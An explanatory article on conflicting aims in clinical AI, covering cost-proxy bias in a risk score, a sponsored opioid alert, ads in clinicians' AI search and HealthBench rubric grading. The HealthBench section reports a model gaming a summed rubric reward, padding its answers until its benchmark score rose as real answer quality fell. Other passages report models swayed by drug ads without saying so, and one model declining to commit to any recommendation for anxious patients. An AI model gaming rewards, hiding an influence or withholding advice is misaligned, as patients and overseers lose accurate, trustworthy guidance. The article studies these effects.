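# Conflicts between patients, clinicians, payers and regulators over what medical AI should aim for

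## The four parties and how their aims enter a clinical system

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians, patients or reviewers a recommendation, a score or an alert about a particular patient's care. It ranges from a one-line equation for kidney function to chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers build each system to score well on some objective. Four parties have a stake in that objective: the patient, the clinician, the payer (a private insurer, a public programme or a national health service) and the regulator who decides what companies may sell. They agree about most patients, but when they disagree, a system that returns a single recommendation has to favour some parties' aims over others'.

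Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, built a case around growth hormone treatment. A 14-year-old boy has always been at about the tenth percentile for height. He has no known mutation that affects growth, and his bone development is not delayed. His growth hormone peaks at 8 in a stimulation test. US practice counts anything above 10 as normal, while many other countries count anything above 7, so his diagnosis depends on where he lives. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, for little or no extra height. The boy may think a possible 2 cm is worth it, but the payer may disagree.

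They put the case to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, three times, telling it to answer as the treating physician, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025), the model recommended treatment when answering as the physician and gave a reasoned scientific case for refusing it when answering as the insurer. This early demonstration used an old model and one patient, and it did not measure how often the answers flip, so it is little more than an illustration. The model was also in one sense working properly, and Yu and colleagues call this kind of steerability desirable. The worry is that a patient affected by the answer would not normally see the instruction.

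### What each party wants

Patients want to get better, but they disagree with each other and with their doctors about what they would give up for it. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and the drugs that prevent those strokes also cause bleeding. In *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, 152 patients chose between hypothetical treatments. Their choices implied that a disabling stroke mattered 16 times as much as a non-major bleed and 2.6 times as much as a major bleed outside the skull. The 164 physicians in the study weighed the outcomes differently. Since the researchers supplied the risks, the difference can't come from one group knowing more about them.

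Clinicians share most of the patient's aims but also have their own, including income and legal safety. Under fee-for-service pay, a doctor earns more by doing more. *Looking inside the lab* (Finocchiaro Castro, Guccio and Romeo, 2024) reviewed 56 laboratory experiments on how people supply health care under different incentives. The results include overtreatment under fee-for-service and undertreatment under capitation, where the doctor gets a fixed sum per patient. Physicians took part in only eleven of those experiments, and most of the others used students. But *How medical insurance payment systems affect the physicians' provision behavior in China* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) recruited 32 physicians, who on average provided more services than was optimal under fee-for-service and close to the optimal amount under a scheme that pays by diagnosis and treatment package. General practitioners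 interviewed for *Time is money* mostly said that medical need, not profit, drives their decisions. Both findings can be true, because a fee can shift doctors' average behavior without any of them noticing its effect in a given consultation.

Fear of a lawsuit can give doctors a reason to follow AI advice when it recommends standard care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave people a fictional lawsuit over a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose, and varied whether the AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor had followed the AI's advice. American adults, asked to imagine themselves as jurors, rated the doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness when the doctor accepted a standard recommendation and 4.74 when the doctor rejected one. German physicians,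 who would serve as court experts, gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were about equal. The incentive to accept standard recommendations is a problem for patients who need something other than the standard treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that doctors may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one. The same review cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

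A payer has to cover everybody on its books out of a limited budget, and that is as true of a national health service as of a private company. American insurers have a further reason to hold back on some kinds of care, which is that their members leave. Fang, Frean and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018*, followed about three million members of Anthem, one of the largest US insurers. Some 21.5% left each year, and only 25% were still continuously enrolled after five years. An insurer that pays now to prevent a heart attack in ten years' time is quite likely saving a competitor's money. The effect is weaker than the raw turnover suggests, since about a third of those who left came back within five years. (One of the four authors worked at Anthem.)

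Risk adjustment can further weaken the case for prevention. It pays insurers more for sicker members so that insurers don't try to avoid them. If the extra payment covers the expected cost of a member's diabetes, the insurer gains nothing by preventing the disease. *Setting incentives right with long-term risk adjustment* gives two real cases. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of the US public programme for older people, vaccination rates fell after the payment formula began to count more diagnoses, including some that vaccines prevent. In Germany's social insurance system, spending on prevention left insurers with a net loss.

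A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a drug that harms people or by holding back one that would have helped them. It is usually easier to identify the people harmed by an approved drug than those whom an earlier approval would have saved. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that the FDA protects its reputation and is most cautious where approving a harmful drug would badly damage that reputation. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, searched for empirical work on pressures of this kind and found 15 studies, over half of them from two research programmes. The evidence does not all point towards caution. Delay also hurts the agency politically, and drugs with wealthy advocacy groups and press coverage behind them got through review faster. Several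 studies found that when the FDA disagreed with its outside advisers, it was usually stricter, but Daval and colleagues found that from 2010 to 2021 it approved drugs more often than the advisers recommended. All of this evidence concerns drugs, and applying it to software is a reasonable guess at best.

*Perceived Potential and Challenges of Supporting Coronary Artery Disease Treatment Decisions* (Sauro, Bajgain and colleagues, 2026) reports what several of these groups in Alberta, Canada, said about the same hypothetical AI tool. The tool would help choose between drugs, a stent and bypass surgery for narrowed coronary arteries. The clinicians talked about lack of time, long-term survival and lawsuits. One feared a "medical legal nightmare" if the software named one procedure as best, the doctor did another and the patient fared badly. Another recalled discussions of whether a shortage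 of beds should decide between a stent and surgery when the choice was close. A patient described choosing a treatment because it carried the lowest chance of incontinence, and doubted that patients think quite like clinicians. The administrator defined value as outcome relative to cost. The industry representative was concerned with selling the tool, because somebody has to buy it and the seller has to show a return on the investment.

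These contrasts are real, but they come from twelve people in mid-2022. Eight were clinicians, two were patients or caregivers, and none were regulators. Some of the views recorded as the patients' came from clinicians speaking for them.

### Where an aim gets in

A party's aims can change what a system recommends without any change to its code. They can enter through the training data, the label, the human ratings, the decision threshold, the prompt or the contract.

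Yu and colleagues start with the equation for estimated glomerular filtration rate, which uses a blood test, age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter. Doctors use the result to set drug doses and decide who qualifies for a transplant. Researchers fitted the original versions to groups made up mostly of Black and White participants, so nobody knew how well they worked for others. The researchers also chose to optimize for accuracy, meaning closeness to the measured filtration rate. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting for race because it improved accuracy. Major hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay access to transplants and treated race as biology, and a national task force then recommended a new equation without race that balanced performance against equity. More data would not have settled how much accuracy to give up for equity.

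The label is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. Developers often cannot observe what they care about, so they use a stand-in, or proxy label, such as cost in place of sickness. The model's predictions then reflect whatever influenced the proxy.

Human ratings matter most for chatbots. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. Hired contractors then write good answers for it to imitate. In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's outputs for the same question, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to those rankings. The developer then trains the chatbot further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The result is a learned objective, a target taken from people's ratings that nobody has written down as a rule. OpenAI used about 40 contractors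 for InstructGPT, an early model made this way, and raters preferred its output to that of a model more than a hundred times its size. Yu and colleagues conclude that the question of which values a model encodes becomes a question of whose values it encodes. Harvard Magazine reports that Isaac Kohane, one of the co-authors, has since argued that the human-feedback step raises deeper ethical problems than biased datasets do. Patients who are not asked to rate outputs have no direct influence on the reward model.

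Developers also have interests, and these can affect what patients are prescribed. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China, which randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before they saw the doctor. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, yet among all those offered it, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending did not change.

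Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to guardrails that protect developers from lawsuits. A bad drug recommendation can end in court, whereas the cost of a needless test falls on the patient or the health system. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal harm as an objective. But the experiment randomized access to the chatbot, not the guardrails, so the motive is an inference. Ordinary medical caution about antibiotics would produce some of the same behaviour. The study also doesn't establish that patients ended up worse off, because doctors widely overprescribe the drugs in question.

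The growth hormone case showed that aims can enter through the prompt, and later work has measured the prompt's effect on newer models. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the cases of 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), presenting each case both in the third person and in the patient's own voice. In the third person, no model declined to commit to a recommendation. When the patient spoke and sounded anxious about treatment, Claude declined to commit in 13 of the 67 cases. All three models recommended open surgery less often when the case was in the patient's voice. Leaving the aneurysm alone remained the most common advice throughout, so the framing had a limited effect.

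In shared decision-making, the clinician brings the evidence, the patient brings values and preferences, and they choose together, so a model's advice should shift somewhat with what the patient prefers. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this in four models by adding patient preferences to written cases, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations 3.5 on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2. A stated preference moved the score by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, although every answer acknowledged the patient's values. On those figures, switching vendors could change the advice more than stating a preference would. The study was a pilot with two cases, one run of each, and no clinician checking the scores, so the comparison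 is only suggestive.

The contract with the vendor also matters, and the patient does not sign it. The buyer picks the model, approves its standing instructions and decides what counts as success. *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI’s Defining Issue*, published by Healthcare Innovation, reports on a 2026 event at which an executive of Elevance Health (formerly Anthem) described automating part of prior authorization, a payer's requirement that it approve a treatment before the patient gets it. Elevance keeps human review for denials, and the executive also stressed affordability. Small changes in the settings of such a system can affect a lot of money. Kohane has estimated that a 3% fall in authorization rates across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars.

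### Putting a number on an outcome

Calculating the decision threshold requires utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad an outcome is to a given party. Medical decision analysis, which has roots in the 1950s, separates the probability of an outcome from its utility. Two people can agree on an outcome's probability but assign it quite different utilities.

The simplest way to measure a utility is to ask someone to place a state of health on a scale from death to perfect health. This leaves out risk, which most medical choices involve. The standard gamble, as Yu and colleagues describe it, includes risk by offering a choice between living some number of years in the impaired state for certain and taking a gamble, with probability p of living those years in normal health and probability 1 − p of dying. An interviewer varies p until the person has no preference. If death counts as 0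 and normal health as 1, the utility of the impaired state is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Someone who would accept up to a 10% chance of death to be rid of a condition gives life with it a utility of 0.9.

The time trade-off asks about years instead. If ten years with the condition are worth the same to someone as eight years in good health, the utility is 8/10, or 0.8. The two methods need not agree even for one person, since only the gamble brings in that person's attitude to risk. Answers to both also shift with the wording of the question. And because interviewing every patient takes too long, analysts usually take average utilities from population surveys, which may fit the patient in the room badly. (How to combine the utilities of people who disagree is a separate problem.)

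### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to act before they know whether a patient has a disease, and how sure they want to be depends on the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with lung cancer. Malaria kills quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable, but a doctor wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy for lung cancer. The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating, judged by a particular person's utilities.

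Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the idea its standard form, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out with four utilities. Let U1 be the utility of treating a patient who has the disease, U2 of treating one who does not, U3 of leaving a sick patient untreated and U4 of leaving a healthy one alone. If the probability of disease is p, then

expected utility of treating = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

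expected utility of not treating = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

At the threshold the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives

p × (U1 − U3) = (1 − p) × (U4 − U2)

The bracket on the left is the benefit of treating a sick person, B. The bracket on the right is the harm of treating a healthy one, H. So p × B = (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = H / (H + B)

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

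Suppose one model predicts a man's risk of high-grade prostate cancer and is accurate, in the sense that of every 100 men it puts at 15%, 15 have the cancer. The algebra for deciding whether to do a biopsy is the same as for treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer. This doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so H:B is 1:9 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would agree to a biopsy only if his risk were 20% or more. His threshold is 20%, or 1/(1 + 4), so his H:B is 1:4.

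Suppose the model estimates that man's risk of cancer at 15%, which is above the doctor's threshold for a biopsy but below the man's own. Both agree that 15 of 100 men like him have cancer. If one unnecessary biopsy counts as one unit of harm, biopsying all 100 causes 85 units of harm. The benefit is 15 × 9 = 135 units on the doctor's values but only 15 × 4 = 60 on the man's.

Software that recommends a biopsy above a fixed cut-off applies one threshold to every case, even though the parties may disagree about where it should be. If the software shows only the estimated risk, such as 15%, the choice is left to whoever reads the number, who might be the doctor, the patient or an insurer's reviewer. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (2025) assumes the model is correct but still allows thresholds to differ among patients and clinicians.

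A better model would reduce the conflict but not remove it. If a new test split the 100 men into 80 with a risk of 5% and 20 with a risk of 55%, there would still be 15 cancers, but the doctor and the patient would agree about every man. Real models will still leave some people between 10% and 20%, and the doctor and the patient will still disagree about them. Better prediction also doesn't help when the parties disagree about the benefit itself. Even if a model could predict with certainty that growth hormone would make the 14-year-old exactly 2 cm taller, the boy could still want it and the insurer could still refuse, because B may be zero or less for the insurer after subtracting the price.

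Which model is better can depend on whose threshold is used. Decision curve analysis compares models by their net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly flagged minus the share wrongly flagged, with the second share multiplied by p*/(1 − p*), where p* is the threshold. In an invented example, two tests are given to 100 men. Test A finds 10 cancers and causes 30 unnecessary biopsies, while test B finds 8 and causes 15. At the doctor's 10% threshold, A is better, scoring 10 − 30/9, or about 6.7 per 100 men, against 8 − 15/9, or about 6.3, for B. At the patient's 20% threshold, B is better, scoring 8 − 15/4 = 4.25 against 10 − 30/4 = 2.5 for A.

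## A risk score trained on cost and an alert paid for by a drug maker

Threshold calculations are useful only if the model predicts what the parties care about. A model trained on a proxy label can predict the proxy accurately and still rank patients wrongly. The best-documented example comes from American care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems and insurers use software to find the patients who would benefit most.

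*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of these commercial scores. The team had the score's inputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health, which outside researchers can rarely get for a product on sale. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. For those above the 55th, it sent their doctors background information and asked them to consider enrolling the patients.

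### Cost in place of need

The software predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. It did not use race. The hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need.

There were good reasons to choose cost. Sicker people use more care on average, and insurers already have spending figures for every member, whereas there is no single agreed measure of health. The programme was also partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. The rest of the industry also used cost. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used scores by how well they predicted it. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools.

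But sick people who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick people who get it easily. Black patients in the data cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of their spending went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely causes, including transport, jobs and childcare that make appointments hard to keep, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

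A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. These differences appear in laboratory results and clinic measurements, so the gap does not come only from how doctors record diagnoses.

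The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, so checking it against its own target would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to see how many places in the programme depended on this. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real score could be expected to match that, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance. The simulation also measured need by counting chronic conditions, which is a closer proxy than cost but still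 a proxy.

### Three labels for the same patients

An invented example shows how the label can change who gets help. Four patients are competing for two places in a programme. Patient A takes an expensive arthritis drug but is otherwise fairly well. Patient D has six chronic conditions and rarely sees a doctor, because she can't get time off work. In this example, the hospital can predict every figure in the table perfectly.

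| Patient | Total cost next year | Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | Active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 (1st) | $4,000 (4th) | 2 (4th) |
| B | $22,000 (2nd) | $9,000 (2nd) | 3 (3rd) |
| C | $15,000 (3rd) | $12,000 (1st) | 5 (2nd) |
| D | $9,000 (4th) | $6,000 (3rd) | 6 (1st) |

A and B get the places if the label is total cost, C and B if it is the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and D and C if it is the number of chronic conditions. Better prediction would not help D under either cost label, because the predictions are already perfect.

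Obermeyer and colleagues ran the same comparison on real patients. They trained three new models that differed only in their label, and none used race as an input. For each label, the table shows what share of the highest-scoring 3% of patients was Black, and what share of the whole population's costs and chronic conditions that 3% accounted for.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
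|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients also accounted for less of the spending, 12.1% instead of 16.5%, so the new label would suit a payer less well if it only wanted to reach the biggest spenders. It is less clear how much the payer would lose in savings. Care-management programmes mostly work by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they tend to raise spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost may therefore be a better label than total cost even for a payer that cares only about money.

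The hospital asked doctors to review every patient who scored above the 55th percentile, which gave them a chance to correct the ranking. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number from each band of scores at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment. That is a guess, but it fits the enrolment figures.

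The manufacturer learned of the findings only after Obermeyer and colleagues had finished their analysis. It repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to test a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, even though the new label still gave some weight to cost, the payer's aim.

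Later researchers have used the case to look for ways to catch a bad label earlier. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimated how much data it needed for each racial group. If two groups with the same "high-risk" label need different amounts, the label probably picks out different kinds of patient in each. They tested this on 1,024 patients from a claims dataset with the same three labels. The estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but did not clearly differ when it was chronic conditions. A developer could therefore test a label on a small sample before building a score. But the researchers were testing a method on public data, and did not examine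 which labels are used in the scores that hospitals buy today.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the care-management case to examine the choice of inputs. When the label is a biased proxy, adding data about each patient can make a score worse at finding need. Suppose people who live far from a clinic are as sick as everyone else but see doctors less often. Adding distance to the model will improve its predictions of cost, but it will also lower the scores of people who live far away, even though they need just as much help.

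### An alert with a sponsor

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made electronic health record software, which doctors use to keep notes, look up test results and prescribe. The software also showed alerts suggesting what a doctor might do for the patient whose record was open. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), the company asked a major opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain, meant to get doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours.

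The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and had a say in its design. Practice Fusion promoted the deal as a good investment because doctors would write more prescriptions. In a criminal settlement, it admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks in exchange for using its software to influence opioid prescribing.

Prosecutors also alleged that Practice Fusion made thirteen other deals with drug companies for alerts meant to raise sales. They said that in such deals the company let sponsors help choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it and in some cases draft its wording. A sponsor could use any of these to increase sales without making a false statement. For example, it could choose the respectable guideline most favourable to its drug, or widen the criteria so that the alert appeared for patients with milder symptoms, in effect lowering the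 treatment threshold. The Department of Justice said the alerts "did not always reflect accepted medical standards", which implies that some did.

The announcement gives little basis for judging how much harm the alerts caused. Clinicians wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but some of those patients would have received the drugs anyway. The announcement also doesn't include how often the pain alert fired.

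Practice Fusion agreed to pay a criminal fine of about $25.4 million, to forfeit the nearly $1 million it had been paid, and to pay about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The $145 million total covers more than the alerts, because some of the civil money settled a separate claim that the company had misrepresented its software's features to get it certified. The civil claims remain allegations, except for what the company admitted in the criminal case. The criminal case was the first against a maker of health record software. Under the agreement, Practice Fusion could still take money for alerts, but it had to hire an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before release. It also had to publish documents about its conduct.

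### An unexamined proxy and a purchased aim

The care-management score was trained to predict cost because the payer's records made cost a convenient label and the industry had settled on it. The usual accuracy checks measured how well a score predicted that same label. Nobody paid the score's maker to disadvantage Black patients, whereas the opioid maker paid to set the pain alert's aim. Clinicians could not see either objective on the screen, where the score looked like a ranking by need and the alert looked like medical advice.

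The two problems call for different checks. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the score by comparing it with health records, without needing to know anyone's motives. A similar check on a sponsored alert would catch advice that departs from accepted practice, but it would miss an alert that steered doctors from one acceptable drug to another. To detect that, someone would have to read the contract or compare the alert with an unsponsored one.

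The two products also differ in how easy they are to fix. The risk score's manufacturer could retrain it to predict something other than cost and still have a product to sell. Practice Fusion could not take the opioid maker's aim out of the pain alert without removing the reason for the payment. Purchased aims can be public, as in Medicare's formula for paying companies that review treatment requests with AI. Researchers have proposed labels disclosing how a clinical AI system handles choices that depend on values, which might have prompted questions about both products.

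### Advertising in clinicians' search tools

In 2025 and 2026, the question of who pays arose again with OpenEvidence, an AI search tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. It is free to verified US physicians and sells advertising, much of it to drug companies. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* (2026) relays an NBC News report that about 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026, in almost 27 million clinical encounters. EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians’ medical search* cites an estimate of about $150 million a year in advertising revenue.

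Doctors often use OpenEvidence for treatment decisions, which drug companies want to influence. A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 examined 271 million questions from more than 950,000 US clinicians. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language blog post about the study, 33.1% of the questions concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal's publisher licenses content to the company. The study did not measure whether the answers were right.

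OpenEvidence (2024) states in its advertising policy that advertisers cannot influence its answers, and that the systems producing answers and advertisements are "fully unconnected". It argues that advertising lets it serve doctors in small practices on the same terms as those in rich institutions. This is a real benefit, because a subscription would exclude some of those doctors. But the policy allows contextual advertisements, which are matched to the content around them, and "native" ones, which usually imitate that content's style. The company can also change the policy at any time.

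If OpenEvidence separates its advertising system from the one that answers questions, as described, advertisements can't change the model's answer, but they could still affect a prescription by changing the doctor's mind.

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai that shows what could happen without that separation. The researchers gave 12 general-purpose models 33 cases written by physicians, each either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. When they answered in their own words, they mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time.

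The advertisements mostly shifted choices among appropriate drugs and did not clearly increase recommendations for unsuitable drugs or unsupported supplements. This limits the likely harm to patients, but a reviewer who checked each answer against guidelines could easily miss the influence. To detect it, a health system would have to run the same cases with and without promotional content and compare the answers, which is one of the steps the researchers recommend.

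Susceptibility varied widely by developer, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), another French-language post. The advertisement raised the choice of the promoted drug by more than 20 percentage points in Google's three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models tested. The researchers used versions from February 2026, so the figures may not hold for current models, but the differences suggest that developers can reduce the effect. The researchers did not test OpenEvidence or examine whether any doctor or patient acted on the answers.

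Critics of OpenEvidence are more worried about how advertisements might influence doctors' thinking. The Miami Herald reported that users see advertisements while they wait about five seconds for an answer. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* (2026) urges doctors to avoid any decision support tool that carries drug advertisements. EBSCO sells a competing product, so it has an interest in saying so. But it also quotes a rule from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors that best practice forbids selling advertisements meant to appear beside editorial content about the same product. EBSCO says that some AI tools now sell such advertisements. It does not accuse advertisers of altering the answers.

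A doctor who sees a labelled advertisement knows that a company paid for it, unlike a doctor who saw Practice Fusion's pain alert. That knowledge may not protect the doctor. The models in the Mount Sinai study were also shown the label, though this is weak evidence about physicians.

OpenEvidence grew by signing up individual clinicians, which let it avoid the usual hospital purchasing process. By May 2026 it was pitching to hospitals while facing questions about its reliance on advertising (STAT, *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals. ‘We’re not crazy monsters’*). On December 3 it offered every US hospital free integration into its electronic health records (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). If the advertisements come with it, drug companies will pay to reach doctors inside the record system, where Practice Fusion showed its alerts. A hospital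 can insist on an integration without advertisements, but it has less bargaining power over a free product.

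## Medical assistants trained and graded on physicians' judgments

Developers give the people who rate a chatbot's answers influence over it by treating their judgments as the standard for a good answer. At first, developers hired general raters. Yu and colleagues describe how OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors on crowdsourcing websites and kept those who passed a test of sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. That sensitivity helps raters judge whether an answer is offensive, but not whether a drug dose is right.

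OpenAI now asks physicians to judge health answers. The best-documented result is HealthBench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method) released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a layperson or clinician. Software generated some of them, and others came from people trying to make models fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages.

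### From criteria to a score

Each conversation has its own rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in all, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark of similar design. A criterion describes something an answer might do, and carries positive points if physicians want to see it and negative points if they don't. In one case described in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, an answer about leg cramps gains 5 points for listing electrolyte imbalance as a possible cause and loses 7 for suggesting cold. (The Japanese reviewers questioned the evidence for both.)

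A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula:

score = sum of the points for every criterion met / sum of all the positive points

Suppose a parent writes only that their baby has a fever. The rubric below is invented, as are the two answers.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
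|---|---|---|---|
| Says that any fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical care | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Asks how old the baby is | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Gives advice on fluids | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Lists other warning signs, such as a rash | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Gives a drug dose without knowing the baby's age or weight | −6 | Not met | Not met |

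The positive points total 28. The short answer scores 13/28, or 46%, and the long one scores 15/28, or 54%, although it leaves out the advice that matters most if the baby is six weeks old. If the long answer also gave a dose, its score would drop to 9/28, or 32%. Had the physician given the first criterion 10 points instead of 7, the short answer would have scored higher, at 52% to 48%. So the choice of weights can decide which answer scores higher. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason why one point counts for more than another.

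Some rubrics also contain conflicting criteria. *JHealthBench-L* describes a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer who asks which screenings to have. Two criteria, worth 7 points each, favour listing checks for other conditions and giving general lifestyle advice, while four others penalise straying from the question. About a third of the 67 items flagged in the Japanese review had problems that came from the original criteria, including duplicates and unfinished text.

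Adding up points causes more trouble when a developer trains a model on the total. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small models on medical rubrics from another collection, with a sum of this kind as the reward. The smaller model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, written by practising physicians and kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

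The researchers then grouped the criteria so that a group earned points only if the answer met all its criteria, and added conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled a group's points. Trained on this reward, the smaller model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below its starting score. A language model did all the marking, and much larger commercial models may behave differently. But the result suggests that having physicians write sound criteria isn't enough, because whoever decides how to combine them also decides whether advice on fluids can make up for a missed emergency.

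### How often the physicians agreed

OpenAI also had physicians mark answers to check the grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 of the 262 physicians. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians marked it. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

That is less agreement than it sounds, because the physicians marked a criterion as met about 77% of the time, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports using it as the grader, but it also means the grader has no firmer standard than the physicians had.

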